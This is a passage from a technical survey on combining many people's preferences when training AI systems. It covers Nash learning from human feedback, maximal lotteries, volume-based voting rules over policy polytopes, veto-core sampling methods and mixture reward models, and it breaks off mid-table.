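3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by exp(η · its win rate), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.

Many algorithms for such games cycle around the equilibrium, and only the average of all their past policies converges. Storing that average would take a lot of memory for language models. With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges, and after *T* steps its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). The bound gets worse as the penalty gets weaker. If τ is 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps.

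This proof assumes that the program stores and updates the probability of each response separately. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation. They sample one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the base model, then use the preference model's output as the reward for the first response.

They tested the approach on summaries of online posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The weight of the base model in the opponent's mixture had a large effect. With a weight of 0.125, the trained policy beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons and a policy trained only against itself in 59.2%. With a weight of 1, where the opponent was always the base model, the trained policy beat the RLHF baseline in only 14.8%.

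Munos and colleagues caution that this comparison of the two approaches isn't fair, because they did not tune the methods carefully and the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The comparison also relies on a single judge, so it can't show how well a method handles disagreement between people.

The win rates contain a small cycle. The RLHF baseline beat the self-trained policy in 51.1% of comparisons, and the self-trained policy beat an average of policies from another variant in 51.2%. That average beat the RLHF baseline in 51.0%. With margins this small, the cycle may be noise. It also doesn't affect which policy wins, since the policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all the others.

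### Learning by self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the same equilibrium without training a reward model. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, works as follows for a robot or another agent that acts over time:

1. Run the current policy once and record what it does.
2. Compare this run with a stored list of recent runs, typically 10 to 100 of them.
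3. Use the average result of these comparisons as the reward for the run, divided equally among its time steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Add the new run to the list, remove the oldest, and repeat.

A single copy of a learning algorithm can represent both players in the search for an equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so two copies that start from the same policy get the same updates at every step.

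The guarantee is that the average of the policies over training approaches an equilibrium if the learning algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight.

In the first test, three simulated groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but the combined majority preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly. Training with a continually updated reward model usually produced a policy that chose a single option.

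The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The comparison rule divided the surface into eight slices around the starting point. Ending in any slice lost to ending in the next slice around the circle, and within a slice, farther out was better. Over the course of training, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the starting point, so on average it covered the directions evenly, as an equilibrium should. But at any one time the policy headed mostly in one direction, so deploying the latest policy would not give people the lottery.

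When a single reward function explained all the comparisons, self-play learned at least as fast as the reward model on the tasks tested. When the researchers reversed some comparisons at random, self-play did noticeably worse on several tasks, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. All the preferences were simulated, so the tests show that the method can find an equilibrium but don't show whether people would like the result.

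*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this learning problem, in 2023. They reduced it to finding an equilibrium in a game with ordinary numerical rewards. Ye and colleagues later analysed learning both from a fixed data set and from new comparisons.

Later research has tried to make training stable when the policy is a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges under a simple form of self-play, but its analysis suggests that training this way may be unstable. The paper therefore puts the self-play updates inside a proximal-point method, which solves a series of easier problems that each discourage large moves from the previous solution. It proves that this version converges and tests a practical form, Nash Prox, on language models. In June 2026,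 Halpern and colleagues cited six other methods that follow the same general approach.

### When an equilibrium exists

With finitely many options, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. An infinite set of options needs further conditions to guarantee one. For example, if everyone prefers larger numbers and any number is available, there is no maximal lottery, because for any lottery, some number is large enough to beat it nearly every time.

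Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an equilibrium exists if the payoff is continuous and the option space is compact (closed and bounded, for points in ordinary space). If people's preference functions are continuous, Bradley-Terry noise makes the margin continuous too. But if Ana, Ben and Clara always choose the closer setting, the margin jumps where two settings are equally far from someone's favourite, so the theorem doesn't apply. A program can still find a lottery over any finite sample of settings, though a finer sample might give a quite different lottery.

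Swamy and colleagues instead assume that the set of policies is compact and convex, and use Maurice Sion's minimax theorem. The policies that a fixed-size neural network can represent need not form a convex set, so the guarantee may not cover the networks developers train.

Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that even a cyclic preference has a best option on every compact convex set if it is continuous and convex. Convexity requires, among other things, that a mixture of options that all beat *x* also beats *x*. Majority preferences over room settings lack this property because the settings (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.435) and (0.25, 0.435) all beat the centroid, which is their average. Lotteries avoid the problem because the payoff from a lottery is the average of the payoffs from its options.

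### Brandl and Brandt's theorem

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) use this to get around Arrow's theorem. In their model, an outcome is any mixture of a finite list of options. They assume that individual and group preferences are continuous and convex and satisfy a symmetry condition, but allow these preferences to contain cycles. Under their version of Arrow's last condition, the group's preferences over mixtures of any subset of the options depend only on people's preferences over those mixtures.

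They also require unanimity and equal treatment of people, and assume that people's possible preferences are sufficiently varied. They then prove two results:

- With at least four options, a suitable rule exists only if people compare mixtures in one particular way. A person prefers one lottery to another exactly when a draw from the first is more likely to be the better of the two.
- With at least five options, the only suitable rule then adds up people's pairwise preferences with equal weights. The group prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected majority margin is positive.

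The group's best outcomes under this rule are the maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the result as an argument for using them in AI alignment.

Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with a vote by 100 delegates on four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 votes but loses to A and C by 80. The rule gives A, B and C weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, in line with the formula for a three-option cycle, and gives D zero weight. If we treat the weights as shares of money, the result is a single budget with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military.

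Expected-utility preferences don't generally fit the theorem. If everyone has such preferences and the group must have them too, a suitable rule exists only when each person sorts the options into at most two classes. The rule that the theorem selects also ignores strength of preference. People who compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result can have cyclic preferences themselves. Suppose a person ranks four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* from best to worst. They prefer *c* for certain to a lottery with a 40% chance of *a* and a 60% chance of *d*. They prefer that lottery to a second one with a 60% chance of *b* and a 40% chance of *d*, because the first is better 40% of the time and worse 36% of the time. But they prefer the second lottery to *c* for certain.

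The mixtures form a very restricted continuum. A person's ranking of the original proposals determines how they compare every mixture, so their preferences can't reflect diminishing returns to spending on health. The proposals must also be *affinely independent*, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. A space with *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* + 1 such proposals. The room's settings have only two dimensions, so they allow three proposals, fewer than either result requires. If we instead treat mixtures as shares of time, so that the room alternates between settings, the proposals no longer need to be affinely independent, but an equal mixture of two settings is no longer the setting halfway between them.

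### Objections to a random choice

People may be more willing to accept a random choice when the options can be shared out over time or across many cases. A language model already samples its responses, so over many conversations users see each response about as often as its probability implies. A thermostat can divide the day between settings. But a patient who misses out on a donor kidney in a random draw gets no share of it, and may want a reason other than chance.

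People might also unanimously prefer a compromise to the lottery. Suppose three people rank four options as A > B > D > C, B > C > D > A, and C > A > D > B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to each of them by two votes to one. The maximal lottery therefore picks A, B or C with probability one third each. Suppose also that each person values the options, from first to last, at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0. The lottery then has an expected value of 0.65 for each person, while D guarantees everyone 0.9.

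Brandl and Brandt's assumption about how people compare lotteries rules out this complaint, because each person has a two-thirds chance of getting something better than D. They cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence that people compare lotteries this way. But anyone who cares how bad the remaining outcome is could reasonably choose D. The welfare guarantee for maximal lotteries limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

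Randomness doesn't ensure a fair share for minorities either. Liu and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner. But if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, with no other options, the lottery always selects A. Letting a randomly chosen person decide would select B 49% of the time.

Near-duplicates also cause difficulty on a continuum. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding an exact copy of an option doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding an approximate copy can, however close it is. For example, suppose A beats B with 51% of the votes, so the lottery always selects A. We then add A′, a slight variation on A that 60% of people prefer to A. A few people rank A above B and B above A′, so B beats A′ with 51%. The three options now form a cycle, and B's probability in the lottery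 rises from zero to 83%.

The penalty for moving away from the base model can soften such jumps. With finitely many options, the unique equilibrium of the penalised game changes continuously with the margins. But the penalty also pulls the lottery towards responses that the base model produces often, so the result again depends partly on how many versions of each answer the base model tends to generate.

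## Ranking policies by the volume of policies they beat

Borda's rule scores an option by counting the alternatives that each voter ranks below it. Alamdari and colleagues extend this to policies, which are usually too numerous to list. A problem with 243 states and 6 actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies that always take the same action in the same state, and infinitely many that sometimes choose at random. We can instead represent policies as points in a solid shape and measure what share of its volume a person ranks below a given policy.

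### The occupancy polytope

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a hall and a kitchen. Each minute in the hall, it either stays or goes to the kitchen, and after a minute in the kitchen it always returns. Its policy is a single number *p*, the probability of leaving the hall. In the long run it spends a share *p*/(1 + *p*) of its time in the kitchen, which is a third when *p* is 1/2. For someone who only wants a clean kitchen, a policy's value is therefore a curved function of *p*.

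We get a straight line if we describe the policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists the long-run frequency of each state-action pair. If the robot leaves the hall with frequency *x*, it is also in the kitchen with frequency *x*, and it stays in the hall with frequency 1 − 2*x*. The frequency *x* can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the value of a policy to the person who wants a clean kitchen is *x*.

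In general, a list of frequencies d(*s*, *a*) is possible if it meets three conditions:

- No frequency is negative.
- The frequencies add up to 1.
- The process leaves each state as often as it enters it. In symbols, Σₐ d(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) · d(*s*′, *a*′), where the second sum covers all pairs (*s*′, *a*′) and P is the probability of moving to *s*.

These conditions are all linear, so the possible lists form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat faces. Each point gives a policy, because dividing d(*s*, *a*) by the total frequency of state *s* gives the probability of taking action *a* there. Person *i*'s average reward per step is

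Jᵢ(d) = Σ d(*s*, *a*) · Rᵢ(*s*, *a*),

which is linear in the frequencies for any reward function Rᵢ. The policies that a person likes less than a given one therefore all lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. With discounted rewards, later steps count for less and the third condition also involves the starting state, but the return is still linear.

### Replacing counts with volumes

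For each person, Alamdari and colleagues measure a policy by the share of the polytope that it beats:

Fᵢ(d) = volume of {*x* : Jᵢ(*x*) ≤ Jᵢ(d)} / volume of the whole polytope.

This is also the probability that the person likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope. For the person who wants a clean kitchen, the robot's policy with *p* = 1/2 has *x* = 1/3, so it beats two thirds of the policies.

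The share doesn't depend on the unit or zero of anyone's reward function. Doubling Rᵢ doubles both sides of the inequality, and adding a constant to every reward adds that constant to both sides because the frequencies sum to 1. Shaping doesn't change the share either. Range scaling also removes the unit and zero, but it uses only the returns of a person's best and worst policies, while Fᵢ depends on how returns are spread across all policies.

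The relative sizes of one person's rewards still matter because they set the angle of the cut, but the overall size has no effect. Someone who is nearly indifferent between all policies therefore has as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake. If the nearly indifferent person's fitted rewards are mostly estimation error, that error has the same influence.

### Four rules on a triangle

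Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara share a machine that has one state and three actions, and each of them wants to avoid a different action. The policies form a triangle with one action at each corner. If a policy takes Ana's unwanted action with probability *p*, then for Ana it beats every policy that takes that action more often. Those policies fill a smaller triangle at that action's corner. Its sides are 1 − *p* times as long as the original's, so it covers (1 − *p*)² of the area.

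| Policy | Ana | Ben | Clara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action a third of the time | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Ana's and Ben's unwanted actions, half the time each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always Ana's unwanted action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Volume-based Borda* picks the policy with the highest total. Here that policy always takes the action one person doesn't want, which is the worst policy for that person. If each person instead wanted a different action, the shares would be 1 − (1 − *p*)², and Borda would choose the uniform policy.

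Under *approval*, a person approves of any policy that beats at least a share α of the polytope, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If α is 0.44, all three people approve of the uniform policy. If α is 0.5, a person approves only when the probability of their unwanted action is at most 0.29. Three probabilities that small can't add up to 1, so the winning policy gets only two approvals.

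A policy is *q-quantile fair* if, for every person, it beats at least a share *q* of all policies. The max-quantile rule chooses the policy with the largest *q*. In the triangle, this is the uniform policy, with *q* = 4/9, because any other policy takes some action more than a third of the time. The rule ignores how many people are on each side. With two actions, if 99 people want the first and one person wants the second, the chosen policy takes each action half the time.

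The *proportional veto core* protects groups according to their size. Hervé Moulin proposed it in 1981 for finite lists of options. Chaudhury and colleagues extended it to a continuum of options in 2024 for federated learning, in which several participants train one model without sharing their data. Their options are models, and they measure volume in the space of models. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same idea to policies.

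A coalition containing a share *v* of the people can block a policy if the alternatives that all its members prefer to it fill at least 1 − *v* + ε of the polytope's volume, where ε is a small margin. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if the alternatives they all prefer to it fill at least 40% of the volume, plus the margin. The core contains every policy that no coalition can block.

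The uniform policy in the triangle is in the core. To block it alone, Ana would have to prefer more than two thirds of all policies to it, but she prefers only 5/9. To block it together, Ana and Ben would have to agree on more than a third, but they agree on only 2/9. The policy that always takes the action Ana doesn't want is not in the core, because Ana prefers every other policy to it.

Chaudhury and colleagues' procedure finds a policy in the core as follows:

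1. Start with the whole polytope.
2. Let the first person remove the policies they like least, up to slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume, where *n* is the number of people.
3. Let each other person do the same with what remains.
4. Choose the remaining policy with the highest sum of returns.

No coalition can block a policy that survives. Each member removed their worst policies first, so they never removed a policy they prefer to the survivor. The set of policies that all members prefer to the survivor therefore doesn't overlap with what the coalition removed. Since the coalition removed a share of nearly *v*, that set is too small for a veto.

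The last step makes the result Pareto efficient, because a policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would also have survived and would have had a higher sum. But a sum of raw returns again depends on people's units. Scaling each person's returns by their range avoids this, though the choice among the survivors then depends on everyone's best and worst policies. Alamdari and colleagues use the same step to choose among the many policies that can tie under approval or quantile fairness.

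### Why every policy problem has a fair point

However many people there are, and whatever they want, some policy beats at least 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, of the polytope for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove this with Grünbaum's inequality, the geometric fact behind Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% majority rule. For a convex body with *d* dimensions, any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least

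(*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*

of the volume on each side. This is 1/2 for a line and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/*e* as *d* grows.

The extreme case is a cone. Its centroid lies *d*/(*d* + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. A cut through the centroid parallel to the base therefore leaves a smaller cone at the tip, which is the original scaled by *d*/(*d* + 1) in every dimension. In the triangle, the policies that Ana likes less than the uniform one form a tip of this kind.

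The policy at the centroid of the polytope achieves the guarantee. For each person, the cut between better and worse policies passes through this point, so the worse side holds at least 1/*e* of the volume. This bound does not depend on the number of people. A policy in the veto core guarantees any one of *n* people only about 1/*n*, although it offers more to a large group whose members agree. Babichenko and colleagues introduced quantile fairness for dividing indivisible items, where they could guarantee only 1/(2*e*), and only if a conjecture in combinatorics is true.

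An example with *m* actions and *m* people, each wanting to avoid a different action, shows that the bound can't be improved. Any policy gives some action a probability of at least 1/*m*, so for the person who wants to avoid that action, the policy beats at most (1 − 1/*m*)^(*m* − 1) of the polytope. In the published proof, each person instead gets a reward for one action. With three actions, the uniform policy then beats 5/9 of the polytope for everyone, which is above the bound. Reversing the sign of the rewards fixes the proof.

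The centroid is a poor choice of policy because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Even if everyone wants the same action, the centroid takes all the actions equally often.

### Which rules a computer can carry out

The max-quantile rule is comparatively easy to compute. For a given *q*, an algorithm finds the return each person needs for a policy to beat a share *q* of policies. It then checks whether any point of the polytope gives everyone at least their required return. This check is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. A binary search finds the largest *q* that passes this check.

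The program also needs volumes, which are hard to compute exactly in many dimensions. Alamdari and colleagues rely on a 1991 algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that uses random sampling to approximate the volume of a polytope in polynomial time.

Approval is harder to compute. When α is 1, the rule looks for a policy that is optimal for as many people as possible. We can represent people as points in a network, with a link between any two who are in conflict. Each link gets a state with one action for each of the two people. A person's optimal policy takes their own action in every state that involves them, so no policy can be optimal for two linked people. The rule therefore has to find the largest set of people with no links between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√*n* of the highest possible number of approvals.

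Alamdari and colleagues prove that approval remains NP-hard when the threshold α is lowered, as long as it stays above 7/8, even if all rewards are 0 or 1. In the proof, each person cares about two states and wants a particular action in each. Beating more than 7/8 of policies requires the probabilities of those two actions to add up to more than 3/2, so both must exceed 1/2. Rounding the probabilities then gives a definite choice in every state, which turns the task into a hard problem in logic. When α is at most 1/*e*, approval is easy because everyone can approve of the same policy. The proofs don't cover thresholds in between.

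No one has established how hard it is to find the policy with the highest Borda score. As a person's return rises, the share Fᵢ follows an S-shaped curve, steepening and then leveling off. If the best policy puts everyone on the upper part of their curve, the total is concave and standard methods can find the maximum. On the lower part, the total can have several peaks, as it does at the three corners of the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Their mixed integer program rounds returns down to a grid, so it doesn't guarantee a score within a fixed percentage of the best. A *q*-quantile fair policy guarantees at least a fraction *q* of the best score, because its total is at least *qn* and no total can exceed *n*.

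### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, an inspector visits one warehouse or does nothing, so there are six possible actions. A visit returns a warehouse to normal. An unvisited warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

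Each person loses 1 point for every inspection and many more for an incident in a warehouse they care about. The researchers multiplied each person's incident penalties by a random factor, from 0.25 up to the number of people, so some people's reward functions had a much larger scale than others'. They estimated each Fᵢ by sampling 500,000 random policies and fitting an S-shaped curve to the returns.

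The table shows averages over ten random instances of each scenario, with each person's returns scaled from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better. The worst-off rule maximises the lowest raw return, then the second lowest, and so on.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 people with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
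|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people, the sum did badly because the people with large units dominated it. The units did not affect the volume-based rules, which divided the inspector's time more evenly. With ten people, max-quantile produced the least inequality, but its Nash welfare was 0.033 lower than Borda's. The standard errors are about 0.025, so this difference may be due to chance.

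The experiment leaves out an obvious competitor, the sum of returns after range scaling. That sum would also be unaffected by the random factors, and it doesn't require computing volumes. The results show the danger of adding raw returns when units are arbitrary, but they don't show that ranking by volume is better than simpler ways of removing the units. The experiment also used exact reward functions, whereas learned ones contain errors.

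On these problems, each rule ran in less than ten minutes. Sampling the policies took up to two hours per instance with 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms.

### Ranks stop discriminating in high dimensions

The warehouse polytope has 1,215 dimensions, because its 1,458 frequencies must satisfy 243 independent equations. In so many dimensions, nearly all the volume can lie close to mediocre policies.

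If a problem has one state and 100 actions, and a person values only one of those actions, a policy that takes it with probability *p* beats a share 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁹ of all policies.

| Probability of the valued action | Share of policies beaten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63.0% |
| 2% | 86.5% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 99.997% |
| 100% | 100% |

Raising the probability from 5% to 100% makes the policy 20 times as valuable to this person but improves its rank by only 0.6 percentage points. The same problem arises for people who value many actions. If the rewards for the 100 actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, random policies have returns close to 0.5, and a policy worth 0.6 already beats more than 99.9% of them.

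Borda then mostly counts the people who get something clearly better than a random policy. Suppose 99 people want action 1 and one person wants action 2. If these are the only actions, Borda always takes action 1. If we add 98 actions that nobody wants, Borda takes action 1 with probability 51% and action 2 with probability 49%. Any split between 10:90 and 90:10 has a total score within 0.003 of the maximum, out of a possible 100. This may partly explain why Borda's policy was so fair in the warehouse experiment, although its definition doesn't require fairness.

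Approval thresholds become too easy to meet. A policy can beat 90% of policies by giving a person's preferred action a probability of only 2.3%, so 43 people who each want a different action can all approve of the same policy. When many policies tie like this, the tie-breaking rule largely determines which one is chosen.

The veto core becomes very permissive. In the example with 99 people on one side, it includes a policy that takes their action 5% of the time and the lone dissenter's action 95% of the time. The 99 can block this policy only if they all prefer more than 1% of the policies to it, but they prefer just 0.6%.

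The max-quantile rule doesn't add ranks, so small differences between them can still affect the result, but these differences are hard to measure. With 100 actions, a policy that takes someone's valued action 15% of the time will usually beat all of 500,000 random policies, so it gets the same rank in the sample as that person's best policy. Any difference between their estimated ranks then comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Estimating the small share of policies that a policy fails to beat, and comparing these shares on a logarithmic scale, would preserve more detail. But if we added up these logarithmic scores, any policy that was perfect for one person would have an infinite total.

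### The description of the policies matters

Volume also depends on which numbers we use to describe a policy. For the person who wants a clean kitchen, the policy of leaving the hall with probability 1/2 beats two thirds of the polytope if we measure volume in *x*, and one half if we measure it in *p*. For someone who wants the robot in the hall, the same policy beats one third in *x* and one half in *p*. The max-quantile rule therefore sets *p* to 1/3 if we measure volume in *x*, and to 1/2 if we measure it in *p*.

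Occupancy measures are practical because the linear programs and the 1/*e* guarantee require linear returns, but that doesn't make an even spread over them the fair standard of comparison. The spread also depends on the discount factor. If the robot starts in the hall and the discount factor is 0.5, the policy with *p* = 1/2 beats 60% of the polytope for the kitchen's supporter, although that person ranks the policies in the same order as before.

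Copying an action changes the result too. Suppose there are only two actions, A and B, and one person wants A while another wants B. The max-quantile rule takes each action half the time. If we list B twice under different names, a random policy takes one of the two copies two thirds of the time on average. The rule then takes A only 29% of the time, because a policy now has to take B more often to beat half of the policies for the person who wants B.

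### From finite problems to continuous ones

Alamdari and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and leave continuous ones to future work. With infinitely many actions, the space of occupancy measures has infinitely many dimensions, so it has no ordinary volume.

If we divide the actions into a grid, many policies' ranks approach the maximum as the grid gets finer. For example, suppose Ana and Ben's thermostat has settings from 0 to 1, and a policy is a probability distribution over settings. On a fine grid, a policy drawn at random spreads its probability almost evenly over all the settings, so nearly every policy is worth about as much to Ana and Ben as a uniformly random setting. Ana prefers any fixed setting below 0.58 to a uniformly random one, and Ben prefers any fixed setting above 0.42. In the limit, every setting between 0.42 and 0.58 beats essentially all policies for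 both of them, so they can't use the ranks to choose among those settings.

Measuring the volume of the settings themselves avoids this, since a setting of 0.5 beats half of the others for both people. Huang's continuous rule scores options this way. But its scores also saturate when options have many dimensions. If someone's favourite is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, an option nine tenths of the way to the edge still beats 99.997% of the ball.

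For neural network policies, we could measure volume in parameter space, much as Chaudhury and colleagues do for models. But different parameters can produce identical behaviour, so this counts some policies many times. Returns are also not linear in the parameters, so Grünbaum's inequality no longer gives a guarantee.

### Drawing options from a chosen distribution

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with probability under a distribution D that someone chooses. A coalition with a share *v* of the people can block an option if its members all prefer a set of other options to it, and that set has probability greater than 1 − *v* + ε under D. The options can be texts, and D can be the distribution of a language model's outputs.

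Their algorithm doesn't compute any volumes:

1. Draw a large number of options from D.
2. Pick a person at random, and remove the remaining option that this person likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one option is left.

The number of draws depends on ε and the acceptable probability of failure, but not on the number of people or dimensions. For an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 draws. Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of draws that grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². A much smaller sample, growing only with 1/ε, will probably contain an option in the core, but identifying that option requires a larger sample. A positive ε is necessary because, with infinitely many options, the core can be empty when ε is zero. For example, if the options are the whole numbers and everyone prefers larger ones, the whole group can block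 any number by proposing the next.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the dimension can still be weak in high dimensions. Suppose there are 100 actions, everyone wants the same one, and D is the uniform distribution over policies. Of 10,800 random policies, the best typically takes that action about 9% of the time. The algorithm returns this policy, which satisfies the guarantee, although everyone would much prefer a policy that always takes the action.

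Chooi and colleagues give their own reason for doubting an even spread. Suppose the options run from 0 to 1, 99 people like only 0, and one person likes only 1. Only those two options matter, but both have zero volume, so a rule based on volume may choose an option nobody likes. They suggest giving more weight to options that people value, for example by making an option's probability proportional to its total utility. That requires scaling each person's preference function so that its values over the whole space add up to 1, which again means choosing a unit.

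For texts, they consider a language model's output a reasonable D if people accept it as neutral. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and occasionally insults a minority. Even a small minority can then block the insults, because its members prefer the neutral summaries, which have nearly all the probability. A coalition's ability to block an option depends on how often the model produces alternatives the coalition prefers, so a biased model could weaken some groups' vetoes.

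In their experiments, GPT-5-mini simulated 100 people with varied backgrounds, wrote a statement for each person on each of six political topics, and ranked the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then found the smallest ε that put the winning statement in the core for all 100 people and all 100 statements. On abortion, the average ε was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0865 for plurality, which picks the statement with the most first places. A randomly chosen statement averaged 0.0609.

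The veto rule should do well on this measure, since its winner is always in the core of the smaller sample. The results for Borda and plurality are more informative. On all six topics, Borda came second among the rules that chose from existing statements, and plurality did worse than a random choice. The rules came in the same order on collections of real rankings, where they were applied to all the votes.

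The researchers also had a language model write its own compromise statements. Given only the topic, the model wrote statements on abortion that averaged 0.0103 for the mixed population but 0.2775 for a population of simulated conservatives. The veto rule stayed at 0.0013 for the conservatives. This suggests that a compromise written by a model can fit one population much better than another.

### One reward function per person

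Computing volume-based ranks requires knowing how each person values every policy. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a separate model for each user isn't feasible when each has given only a few answers. The methods they describe instead assume that people's rewards are combinations of a few shared components, and estimate only each person's weights on them.

This assumption might also reduce saturation. If every reward is a weighted sum of, say, five features, a policy's return depends only on its long-run average of each feature. The possible averages form a convex shape with at most five dimensions, on which returns are still linear, so the 1/*e* guarantee also holds there. Measuring volume in this smaller space would widen the gap in rank between a mediocre policy and a good one. But the ranks would then depend on the choice of features, and adding a feature that only a few people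 care about could change the outcome for everyone.

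## Reinforcement learning with several reward functions

When people have given too few answers for a program to fit a separate reward function to each person, it can pool the answers of people who seem to want the same thing. Nobody knows these groups in advance, so the program has to find them and their reward functions at the same time.

### Finding the groups

The usual approach is a *mixture model*, which assumes that the population contains K reward functions and that each person holds one of them. A method called expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between two steps:

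1. *Assignment*: keep the K reward functions fixed, and work out which of them best explains each person's answers.
2. *Estimation*: keep the groups fixed, and refit each reward function to its members' answers.

Choosing between a few existing reward functions takes much less data than fitting a new one. If one reward function gives each of a person's answers a probability of 0.7 and another gives each a probability of 0.5, ten answers are about 29 times (1.4¹⁰) as probable under the first. If the two functions describe groups of equal size, the probability that the person belongs to the first group is 97%. After three answers, it is 73%.

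A more flexible approach gives each person a vector of numbers, *z*, and fits a single network that takes *z* as an extra input. People with similar vectors then have similar reward functions, without boundaries between groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two versions in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. IdEmb learns each person's vector together with the network. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a second network to estimate the vector from a person's answers, so it can estimate a new person's vector without retraining. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) object in *Crowd-PrefRL* that VPL needs a lot of data, which they put at 7,500 comparisons per user.

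If everyone answers the same questions, it can be possible to find groups before fitting a reward function. Chhan and colleagues record each answer as 1 or −1 and compute the covariance between each pair of people's answers. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each person a weight, and the sign of the weighted sum of answers to a question becomes the group's label for it. Someone who usually disagrees with the majority can get a negative weight. This is sensible if the disagreement is error, because the opposite of a usually wrong answer is usually right. But if the person wants something different, their vote counts against what they want. It is safer to use the weights to detect a minority, which could then have its own reward function.

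### Thirty simulated users

Kim, Lee and colleagues had devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind. In the United States, the medical versions require software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be impractical for a separate policy for every wearer. Their method, PREC, therefore produces a small number of policies:

1. Train an encoder on everyone's recorded movements, ignoring the labels. It summarises each state and action in 128 numbers and learns to predict how the state will change.
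2. Freeze the encoder and add K small networks, each of which turns the 128 numbers into a reward. The modelled chance that a person labels a clip "good" is σ(average reward over the clip).
3. Assign each person to the group whose reward function best explains their labels.
4. Refit each group's network to everybody's labels, giving members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.05.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps, then train one policy for each reward function on the recorded movements.

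The researchers call the fourth step "leaky". The small weight on outsiders' labels keeps a small group's reward function from fitting a handful of answers too closely. They prove that no round can reduce a lower bound on how well the model explains the labels. The program can still settle on the wrong groups if no single round improves on them.

The experiments tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user had weights on three features, such as posture, energy use and regularity of gait, and labelled a clip "good" if the weighted sum was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 clips for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. In some runs, added noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

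A separate test, with 50 labels per user, used the silhouette score to measure how well the groups matched the users' true weights. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when people are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, compared with 0.62 for the best alternatives, and 0.54 with five groups, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. The main alternatives summarised each user separately before grouping them, so errors about individuals carried over into the groups. This happened even with two methods that had access to the three true features.

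Without added noise, PREC with three or five groups also gave users better policies than a single pooled reward model, separate individual models or either vector method. This held for users' mean utility, mean utility among the worst-off 30% and the geometric mean. The comparison with the vector methods is less informative because the researchers had to rewrite both methods for good-or-bad labels and a fixed data set.

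The table shows how much the leaky step contributed, averaging over runs with two, three and five groups.

| Robot | Mean utility, PREC | Without the leak | Worst-off 30%, PREC | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
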